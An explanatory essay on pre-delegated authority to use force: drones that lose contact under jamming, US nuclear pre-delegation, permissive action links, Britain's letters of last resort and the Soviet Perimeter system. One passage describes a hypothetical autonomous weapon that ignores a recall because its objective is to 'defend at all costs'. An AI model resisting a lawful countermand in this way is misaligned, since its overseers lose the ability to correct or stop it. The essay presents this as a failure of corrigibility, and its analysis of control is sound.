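# Pre-delegated authority for autonomous systems that lose communication with command

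## What happens to an order when the link to command is cut?

Pre-delegation means that a government or commander authorizes someone else in advance to use force under stated conditions without a further order. Armed forces rely on it where they expect communications to fail. Naval captains once sailed with written instructions for situations that might arise months from home. During the Cold War, the United States gave a few senior officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case an attack killed the president or cut him off. Today the recipient may be a machine. Both armies in Ukraine launch drones that continue under onboard programming when jamming breaks the radio link.

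When the link to command is cut, an order can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The commander may change their mind, or a new government may take office, and nobody can tell the recipient.

### A drone, a valley and a ceasefire

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander sends a patrol drone to a valley where the enemy keeps mobile missile launchers. The drone carries an engagement authority, which is permission to attack a given kind of target in a given place and period. This one covers missile launchers inside the valley for the next six hours. Twenty minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the link. An hour after that, the two governments sign a ceasefire. The commander now wants to recall the drone but can't. The launchers are still parked in the valley and look the same as they did that morning.

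What happens next depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour, which is what its software does when contact with the operator stops. Somebody chose this behaviour before take-off. The drone might stop attacking and circle or fly home, in which case the ceasefire holds. But if there had been no ceasefire, the launchers would have survived to fire, and the enemy would have needed only a jammer to save them.

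A drone that loses its link to command might carry on as ordered and break a ceasefire in its first hours with a strike that neither side wanted. This default is already common. The *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) reports that unmanned systems on both sides in Ukraine increasingly fall back on onboard programming when jamming severs the link, and continue until control returns or the mission ends.

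The remaining possibility is that the drone gains wider authority. Suppose the commander had required an operator to approve each strike, so the software could only find a launcher and wait. When the link is cut, the software picks a launcher and attacks without approval. A mild version of this is on the market. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Last Mile module" from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, which the firm advertises as keeping the weapon on target after communications fail. Such weapons mostly fly under human control and switch to autonomous operation when that control breaks down. The extra authority is small if the operator has already chosen the target, but if the software chooses the target too, the whole decision passes to it when the link is lost.

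A drone that stops is fail-safe, meaning that a failure, including loss of contact, leads to no use of force. A drone that carries on, or that gains authority, is fail-deadly, because losing contact leads to force or permits it. (The Soviet Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", is the famous nuclear example.) Designers can also set the default separately for each action. In a fictional reconnaissance mission in Matthew Corbett's *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), jammed drones keep searching a preloaded list of places but leave the decision to fire to a human. A drone that finds a target flies back towards its operator until the link returns and it can report the coordinates.

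### Orders and corrections

The drone in the valley flies under a standing order, which stays in force until somebody withdraws it or it expires. That order rests on the rules of engagement, a commander's directions on when, where and against whom troops may use force. The commander cannot deliver a countermand, a later order that cancels or changes an earlier one.

If command revokes a drone's orders while the link is down, the revocation takes effect only when the link returns and the next transmission gets through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into the hardware of autonomous systems, illustrates this with a fictional rescue drone in the Alps. Until the revocation arrives, the drone's authority ends only where the mission plan already set a limit.

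The person entitled to countermand an order may not be the person who gave it. If the brigade commander is dismissed an hour after launch, the right to cancel the attack passes to the successor. A legitimate correction is therefore a countermand from whoever is lawfully entitled to give it at that time. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions allowed for this. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that the delegated authority lasted only until commanders could reach the president or another "person empowered to act in his stead".

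The discussion so far assumes that the weapon would obey a recall if it received one. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that keeps fighting because its software treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs". Such a weapon lacks what AI researchers call corrigibility.

### What pre-delegation is not

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers (2017) point out that little in the country would get done if a president could not delegate, and they treat pre-delegation as an old practice with unclear boundaries. The useful difference from ordinary delegation is that pre-delegation covers situations in which the superior cannot be reached. Under ordinary delegation, a general who lets a captain choose targets can still overrule the captain the same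 afternoon.

Pre-delegation also differs from succession, which moves a whole office to another person. If the US president dies, the vice president takes over all presidential powers, and the Speaker of the House is next on a list of successors. Feaver and Geers think this is too slow for a nuclear attack, and doubt that more than a handful of the people on the list would be ready to run a war. Another scheme, devolution of command, would pass the president's military role to the secretary of defense and then to the next most senior officer. If links fail, recover and fail again, several people may each have reason to think they are in charge. Pre-delegation gives the commander only conditional permission for certain acts. Legal authority stays with the elected leader, who can take control back once communications return.

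Mission command gives subordinates a different kind of latitude from pre-delegation. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*, under which a commander sets a goal, resources and a time frame, and subordinates choose how to reach the goal. Pre-delegation concerns whether subordinates may use force at all without asking, and it can leave them very little choice in how they use it. For example, a missile crew might have advance permission to fire one weapon at one list of targets.

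Pre-delegation is also different from automation, which concerns who or what performs the act. An officer with sealed orders has pre-delegated authority, but nothing is automated. Feaver and Geers discuss cyber defence, which can involve both. An attack may do its damage before any commander can read the evidence, so the permission given in advance has to cover an automatic response. An autonomous weapon goes further than a simple automatic one. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from the US Department of Defense, of a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and notes that autonomy comes in degrees. The drone in the valley combines pre-delegation with automation, since a human granted the permission and software exercises it.

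### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced the drone's problem decades earlier, with far more at stake. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, explained it to a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, calling it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable on a proper order, even after a devastating surprise attack, because an enemy who believes otherwise has reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or on an unauthorized order.

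Measures that help ensure nuclear weapons "always" work when authorised tend to make it harder to ensure they are "never" used without authorisation, and vice versa. A coded lock makes a warhead useless to a thief, but also to an officer with valid advance orders who cannot obtain the code. The officer therefore needs the code beforehand. Feaver and Geers see this as the weak point of pre-delegation, because a commander equipped to give a legitimate launch order alone can also make an illegitimate one look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. They add close civilian control as a third demand, and judge that pre-delegation favours "always" over both "never" and civilian control.

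While the link works, engineers can ease the dilemma by strengthening that link, because it carries both the order to fire and the order to hold. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) called for both positive signals, to prevent accidental war, and centres of decision and communication that would survive an attack.

Once the link is lost, that option is no longer available. The weapon has no way to tell whether its commander still wants the attack or urgently wants to stop it, so someone must decide beforehand whether it will continue. Stopping guards against an unwanted attack (the "never" requirement) but risks failing to carry out one the commander still wants (the "always" requirement). Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent", and a drone grounded by a lost link can fit either description, depending on whether there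 was a ceasefire.

Whether the drone should carry on depends on how likely the order is to still stand and how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *q* be the chance that the order still stands, given the silence. Let *L* be the loss from sparing the launchers when the commander wants them destroyed, and *H* the harm from destroying them when the commander does not. Carrying on is better only if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*H*. If breaking a ceasefire is nine times as bad as sparing the launchers, *q* has to be above 0.9. A commander can roughly estimate *q* at take-off, but during peace talks it may fall by the hour, and the drone cannot update it.

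If the drone stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can protect the valley simply by jamming the link. Burak Oktenli (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, responds to this objection that leaving a weapon's permissions untouched under jamming "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have the weapon lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it might still navigate and track, and perhaps attack some targets if several onboard sensors agree. This is sensible but incomplete, because agreement among sensors that a launcher is present doesn't show whether the war is still on.

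### Four ways a preloaded order can be wrong

1. **It was wrong when given.** The commander misread the valley, or wrote the instruction too broadly. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut, about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. An order like that covers a medic as well as a gunner.

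2. **The facts changed.** The launchers drove off in the night and a field hospital moved in.

3. **The issuer changed their mind, or someone else now holds the office.** The ceasefire belongs here. Nothing in the valley is different. What changed is what the government wants.

4. **Someone cut the link on purpose.** Usually this is the enemy. It could also be an officer on the drone's own side who dislikes the ceasefire and would rather the recall did not get through. Or the cut may be part of the plan: in the Bakhmut test, according to a later account in Small Wars Journal, the drones severed their own link before searching for targets. That account rests on the word of a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

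An order is stale to the degree that it no longer matches the facts or what its issuer now wants. A good enough camera and classifier might detect a change in the facts, such as a new field hospital at the target. Protection against a change of mind, such as a ceasefire, has to come from a message or from a limit written into the order before launch, because a camera can't detect it.

Deliberate interference poses another problem because whoever can cut a link can often restore it too. Oktenli warns against software that restores full permission as soon as a signal recovers. An enemy could then turn the jamming on and off to influence when the weapon may fire. His rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly, based on evidence that persists.

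### An officer and a program

For most of history, people carried out preloaded orders. A captain opening sealed orders at sea could compare them with the news from the last port and conclude that they no longer made sense. Armies came to expect this kind of judgment from their officers. In the German tradition, as Sonnenberger explains in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a fundamental change of situation justifies departing from an order. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* likewise calls for initiative when existing orders no longer fit the situation. US Army regulations of 1905 advised those writing orders against giving detailed instructions where the situation might change before the orders arrived.

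A program has no such doubts unless someone builds them in. Corbett observes that autonomous systems now in the field need a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without explicit human input when the mission changes. *The Autonomous Battlefield* recommends that commanders specify boundaries, time limits, prohibited actions and grounds for aborting, because fail-safes "must be preprogrammed, not assumed". Someone has to turn the captain's unease into a list of tests, and think of each one before take-off. Refusal to carry out an illegal order also has to be programmed in. Feaver told the senators that the US military trains its people to refuse such orders, and that every generation of leaders had thought it foolhardy to remove humans from the nuclear launch sequence, though the technology to do so had existed for decades.

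Human judgement can lead people to exceed an order as well as to restrain it. Feaver and Geers recount that General Curtis LeMay, head of US Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. A drone confined to one valley by its software will not enter the next one, provided the software and the navigation work. This literalness is an advantage while the order is sound and current, but it becomes dangerous when the order is out of date.

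The other difference is that drones can run identical copies of one program. Eisenhower wanted his few authorised commanders briefed until they were "of one mind" about his instructions. Copying a program produces that uniformity automatically, but it also copies any mistakes. If a thousand officers carry the same sealed order, and each independently has a one in a hundred chance of misreading it, about ten will. If a thousand drones run one program that has a one in a hundred chance of containing the same misreading, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none has the error and a 1 percent chance that all do. Real drones would encounter different situations and would not all fail at the same time, but a shared error could still affect many of them. Ukraine assembled some 3.5 million drones in 2025, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield*, and while nearly all of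 them need a pilot, those that can find and strike targets without continuous control already number in the thousands.

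## How did nuclear states delegate authority in advance?

The fullest public record of nuclear pre-delegation is from the United States, where it began as an exception to presidential control of nuclear weapons. President Truman took personal control of the atomic bomb in August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. When the armed forces asked for custody of the weapons in 1948, he refused to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so whoever held one could set it off. That September the National Security Council put the rule of presidential control in writing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) identifies that text as the origin of today's policy that only the president can order a nuclear strike.

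Eisenhower delegated authority in advance because he doubted that a president could always decide in time. Early warning barely existed, and the White House had no efficient way to send nuclear orders to the forces. In February 1956 he suggested to the National Security Council that a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would use every weapon he had. Two months later Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking American territory. War plans came to involve thousands of such weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

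### What Eisenhower's instructions allowed

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorisation, which added defence against attack from the sea, defence of US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It had no effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them, which took until 1959. Eisenhower kept revising the text into 1960. It stayed secret for four decades, until the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, obtained it after eight years of requests.

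The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the long-range bombers), European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still expected a leak, Burr recounts, and feared that allies would respond by restricting American nuclear weapons on their soil or expelling American forces.

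A commander could act only if a serious attack was under way and there was no time or no way to get a decision from the president. The drafters defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to its major forces, but their examples stretched this definition. James Lay reviewed a draft for the White House in 1958, and *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* points out that one submarine trying to slip submerged into a major American port would count. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether the attacker might instead be from a Middle Eastern country.

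Before retaliating, a commander had to authenticate the attack, or confirm that it had really happened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* cited procedures the president had approved for this and required the commander to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gave more detail on method, requiring the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

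That last step is uncomfortable because it treats silence as evidence of attack, while Eisenhower had insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States. The readable parts of the Atlantic text let a commander infer an attack, though the censored parts may contain further tests.

The limits on targets depended on the emergency. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, laid out four cases in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The summary describes Johnson's updated instructions, which were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

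| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
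| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not cost him his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where a nuclear explosion would hit only military forces. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower, who thought the decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious in such cases.

The fourth case was broader in Lay's 1958 draft, which let commanders strike attacking forces inside the Soviet bloc. Lay warned that, with long-range weapons, this might in effect be retaliation. The later, narrower version still did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. If Soviet tanks overwhelmed American troops in West Germany and Washington did not answer, the European commander could start a nuclear war on his own authority. Burr reports that Eisenhower had reservations about this but believed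 that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

A February 1957 draft also restricted commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary and required an immediate report to the president (summarised in Wellerstein, 2020, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*).

### How the authority spread

Eisenhower tried to keep the authority high in the chain of command. The 1957 authorisation barred delegation below the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. At a meeting in December 1958, he objected to anyone delegating it even that far, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

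In 1959 and 1960, Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, toured command posts in the Pacific to study nuclear command and control for the region's commander, Admiral Harry Felt. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), Ellsberg writes that Felt had passed his own advance authority down to subordinates, to use if they lost contact with him. The links between Washington and Hawaii and between Hawaii and the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average.

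Ellsberg told reporters in 1977 about a major at Kunsan, in South Korea, who had 12 aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China, according to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977). This is evidence of what the major believed, but he may have been wrong about his orders. The declassified papers support Ellsberg's account that Eisenhower delegated authority to senior commanders. The evidence that Admiral Felt delegated it further still comes mainly from Ellsberg.

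If he was right about the outages, losing contact was very weak evidence of war. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack in a tense week is one in a hundred, and the link to Hawaii fails about seven times that week for ordinary reasons. The chance that an attack caused any one failure is then roughly 1 in 700. An officer who tries every other channel and finds that none work has much better evidence, which is presumably why the Atlantic instructions required officers to try them. An officer several levels further down the chain of command would have had fewer channels to try.

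### How it outlasted Eisenhower

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster briefed him on the emergency satchel now known as the football. Burr (2020) notes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that the satchel held a book of the existing advance authorisations. Eisenhower's authorisations would remain in force after he left office unless Kennedy changed or revoked them.

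Bundy urged Kennedy to address the existing pre-delegation instructions. Eleven days later he warned that a subordinate commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions unchanged, and they stayed in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that pre-delegation was not in the US interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson renew it. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) sets out this sequence.

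Johnson renewed the advance authority under the code name Furtherance. A military aide's notes of Johnson's briefing show how unclear the chain of command was. If commanders could not reach the president, power went to the vice president, or to Defense Secretary McNamara if there was no vice president. There was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. McNamara and the Speaker might therefore each have had a claim to the authority to call off an attack.

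That autumn Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the election, said publicly that commanders had advance authority, and Johnson denied it. Bundy advised him to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

Johnson made real changes only in October 1968, three months before leaving office. His new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, explained that if the president was dead or missing during an attack, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was small or accidental. Clifford proposed allowing a limited response against one country and requiring a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous" (*Notes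 of the Meeting*, 1968). The military chiefs present agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which does not mention retaliation against China and under which commanders were to spare the Soviet Union if only forces abroad were under attack. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) suggests that Clifford may have been thinking of one of the general war plans. Too much of the text is still secret to know whether he was. The revised orders also let a commander's "personal authority" pass to someone else if he was unavailable. Johnson's staff appear to have handed the file to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's incoming adviser, but the public record does not show what Nixon did with it.

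Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, found evidence of pre-delegation until at least the late 1980s. The last known formal grant allowed the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, to use low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. That authority ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States eventually eliminated pre-delegation, though Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of it survived.

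A president could have withdrawn the authority by issuing new orders at any time while the communication links worked. But the authority had no expiry date. It lasted from Eisenhower to Johnson because each new president had to act to end it and was busy with other matters.

### Bombers that turn back and warheads that stay locked

Bombers gave Strategic Air Command a particular problem. Aircraft caught on the ground would not survive a surprise attack, but sending them to bomb the Soviet Union on a false alarm would start the war. Its answer in the late 1950s was positive control, which it first called "Fail Safe". Positive control separates taking off from attacking, and it works in this order:

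1. On warning of an attack, the bombers take off and fly towards a set point outside enemy territory.
2. On the way, each crew listens for a coded order to continue.
3. If an order comes, the crew checks it against code material on board, and more than one person must agree that it is genuine.
4. If no valid order arrives by the set point, the aircraft turns back.

The bombers therefore return home if their radio breaks, the enemy jams it or headquarters is destroyed. If they took off because of a false alarm, they return having wasted some fuel.

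The protection ends once the crew accepts an order to attack. The Atlantic instructions told the commander to alert crews that he might recall them before they reached the target, but a crew that doesn't receive the recall continues the attack. The aircraft is therefore fail-safe until the turning point and fail-deadly after it. A ballistic missile has no turning point. Positive control also doesn't stop a commander who has the authority to order an attack from doing so by mistake.

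A permissive action link guards against a different danger, that someone holding a warhead might use it without an order. It is a coded lock that keeps the weapon from arming. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of code. An authenticating code shows that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code physically unlocks the missile or warhead. In the US system, a higher headquarters sends the enabling code with the launch order. The crew must authenticate the order and enter the code before the weapon can arm, so a crew without the code can't fire even if it is sure it has been told to.

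Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for the American nuclear weapons held for NATO in Europe. Ballistic-missile submarines were the last to get them, and their crews could still launch without an outside code until about 1997.

Pre-delegation is still possible with a lock, but an officer with advance authority needs the code beforehand, which limits how far down the chain of command that authority can go. If Felt had held the only codes in the Pacific, the major at Kunsan could not have unlocked his weapons, whatever he believed about his orders. However, the lock checks only the code, not whether the person entering it is still authorized, so a dismissed commander's code works until someone changes it.

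### General Pliyev in Cuba

Lewis and Tertrais describe a Soviet culture of strict control with no pre-delegation outside the Perimeter system of the 1980s. Cuba in 1962 was at least close to an exception. General Issa Pliyev commanded some 40,000 Soviet troops there. Besides the medium-range missiles that caused the crisis, he had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads for short-range Luna rockets, cruise missiles and light bombers.

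Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, said in 1992 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given spoken permission to the commander there, Issa Pliyev, in July 1962. Under it, Pliyev could decide for himself whether to fire his short-range Luna nuclear rockets if the Americans invaded and he could not reach Moscow. In September the General Staff drafted a similar written order, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. Historians disagree about how much authority the spoken permission gave Pliyev after that.

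Moscow soon withdrew whatever authority Pliyev had to use nuclear weapons. On 22 October, hours before Kennedy announced the blockade, Malinovsky cabled him to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October, a second cable expressly barred him from using any nuclear weapons, including tactical ones, without Moscow's approval.

This was a countermand that worked, and it worked because the link was up. If American bombing had cut it a week earlier, Pliyev would have had his conversation with Khrushchev and an unsigned draft to go on. Moscow relied on his obedience, since the tactical warheads had no code locks comparable to the American ones. The permission had no known end date and did not depend on Khrushchev staying in office. The last tactical warheads left Cuba that December, well before he fell from power in 1964, so nobody had to find out whether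 it would outlive him. (Submarine B-59, out of contact near Cuba on the same 27 October, had a separate set of orders.)

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each British prime minister writes four letters, one for the commander of each ballistic-missile submarine. The practice dates from 1972, according to Lewis and Tertrais. Each letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if Britain appears to have been destroyed and no lawful authority answers. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

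Officials have in the past offered prime ministers four options for their letters to submarine commanders: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or place yourself under an ally's command. Only the first resembles the authority Eisenhower gave his generals. The second forbids an attack, but because nobody else knows what a letter contains, an enemy still has to allow for retaliation.

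When a British prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unopened, and the successor writes new ones. This is the clearest case of nuclear authority ending with its issuer. Kennedy could keep Eisenhower's instructions by doing nothing, but a new prime minister has to decide what the letters will say. Officials can't replace the letter on a submarine that is already on patrol, so if an attack destroyed London in the first days of a new government, the commander could in principle open a letter from the previous prime minister. While the prime minister is alive and in contact, the letter has no force, and ordinary orders apply.

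In addition to writing the letters, a British prime minister may secretly name up to three deputies to take the nuclear decision. Britain suspended this arrangement after the Cold War and restored it in 2001. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command also had advance authority to retaliate on its own if a nuclear attack had taken place and no political authority was reachable. British submarines have no permissive action links. The Ministry of Defence argues that they don't need them because so many people on board must act together to launch.

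### North Korea's 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear policy that gives Kim Jong Un, as head of the State Affairs Commission, sole power over nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided beforehand.

North Korea's threshold is lower than Eisenhower's because its command system only has to be in danger, whereas his commanders had to find that they couldn't reach the president. The law does not specify who would judge the danger, whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders, or what would count as an attack on the command system. It is unclear, for example, whether a cyberattack that shuts down a headquarters for an hour would qualify.

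Kim can change the plan whenever he likes, and the parliament can amend the law. After his death, a successor would presumably have the same powers if the officers holding the plan recognised one in time, but the law gives them no way to confirm who the successor is. The authority is meant to make killing Kim pointless, so it cannot expire when he dies.

### Is the added deterrence worth the risk?

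The main argument for pre-delegation is that it gives an enemy less reason to attempt a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership and cut its communications. Suppose an attacker thinks it has an 80 percent chance of destroying the president and every successor before they can respond. Without pre-delegation, it faces a 20 percent chance of retaliation. If surviving commanders have advance authority and would use it three times in four, the chance of retaliation rises to 80 percent.

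American planners had reason for this fear. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* describes official studies in which high-altitude explosions and electromagnetic pulses paralysed communications and cut warning time to as little as seven minutes. These concerns lasted through the 1970s, long after Eisenhower wrote his instructions.

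However, pre-delegation can only deter an enemy that knows about it or suspects it. The United States kept its arrangement so secret that even top-secret studies of vulnerable communications had to avoid the subject, and Johnson denied it in public. Soviet planners may have guessed, but the secrecy suggests that Washington cared at least as much about being able to fight back as about showing that it could. North Korea published its law, which makes more sense as deterrence. Deterrence is an even stronger reason to publicize a system that is said to retaliate by itself.

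But delegation also creates a risk of mistaken use on every day that no attack comes. Suppose ten commanders hold the authority, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using it wrongly. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one mistaken nuclear attack is about 3 percent. If each commander passes the authority to ten subordinates who are just as careful, and only those hundred officers would act on it, the chance rises to about 26 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but this increase is why Felt's decision matters so much if Ellsberg reported it correctly. Once a few commanders are likely to survive an attack, the extra officers add little deterrence and multiply the chances of error.

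Pre-delegation also weakens civilian control. Eisenhower trusted his commanders not to exceed their instructions, and no evidence has emerged that any of them did. But unelected commanders would have decided whether to start a nuclear war, under rules the public didn't know existed. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

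Advance delegation became less necessary as the alternatives improved. Better warning gave presidents more time, and better communications made it harder to cut them off. The U.S. government also worked to keep a lawful successor alive. Since 1980, one senior cabinet member has stayed away from events that gather the whole leadership, such as the State of the Union address, to be ready to take over as president.

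## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and was it automatic?

Soviet leaders also feared a decapitating strike, and in the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter, a backup command system meant to guarantee retaliation. It could send launch orders to the surviving missiles even if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. The better evidence indicates that a few officers in a bunker had to make the final decision, although popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a doomsday machine that fires by itself. Soviet engineers also designed a version that didn't need the officers. The General Staff probably rejected it, but two well-placed officials insisted that it existed.

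Soviet planners had reason to doubt that they could retaliate. Orders came from the top of a very centralised system, and a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The force's research institute estimated 10 percent.

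Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist. According to journalist David Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, where he tested whether a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain and found that it could. The next year his superiors assigned him to perfect Perimeter, which had been having problems, and the system went on combat duty in 1985.

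### From permission to launch

Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on Yarynich for its account of the system. Ezra Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student history paper, summarises that account. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, adds detail on the rockets. Together they give this sequence:

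1. In a crisis, the leadership gives Perimeter advance permission to act.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using light, radioactivity, seismic shock and air pressure.
3. Equipment checks whether the links to the political and military leadership still work.
4. If the permission is in place, the sensors register explosions and the links are dead, the decision passes to three duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground.
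5. If the officers decide to retaliate, they fire command rockets. These carry radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
6. The surviving missiles receive the signal and launch. Missiles in silos can do so without any help from their own crews.

Yarynich visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, so his account of the duty crew is first-hand. The sensors and the advance permission are less certain. Podvig describes both tentatively in his chapter and acknowledges in a note that almost no information exists about the Russian command system. He relies on Yarynich's writings and on a book by Bruce Blair, who learned key details from Yarynich. Where these accounts agree, they may all be repeating Yarynich's testimony.

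The two accounts differ on who must be out of contact before someone else can order retaliation. In Podvig's chapter, the General Staff's main or reserve command centre can give the order with its own codes once it loses contact with the supreme commander, and Perimeter is one channel for sending it. In Hoffman's account, the bunker crew takes over because the military leadership has gone silent as well. The first arrangement is easier to trigger by mistake, because only one person has to drop out of contact.

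### Was there a version without the crew?

The most useful evidence on this comes from interviews with former Soviet officials, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull compiled for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The officials contradicted one another. Yarynich's account, from Hoffman, is included for comparison.

| Witness | Position | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in charge of control systems | The automatic system exists. Sensors fire the command rockets and nobody has to push a button. It is switched on only in a crisis. |
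| Vitalii Kataev | Former Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | A leader lifts a block at the centre, and sensors near each command rocket can then fire it. |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute | He and his staff designed the automatic trigger, but the military rejected it. |
| Andrian Danilevich | Former adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The Soviets explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work. |
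| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | A duty crew makes the decision. |

Korobushin is the main witness for the automatic system, and he should have known whether it was built. But Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic trigger on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin himself. Korobushin also had a motive to exaggerate, because he brought the system up to show that American plans for nuclear strikes, which reportedly included early attacks on the Soviet leadership, would have been futile.

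Kataev isn't a fully independent witness either, because he joined in Korobushin's interview, which took place in Kataev's office. Hines and colleagues generally tried to interview people alone so that they would not influence each other. Surikov, by contrast, was admitting that his superiors had rejected his own design, and people don't usually invent that kind of admission.

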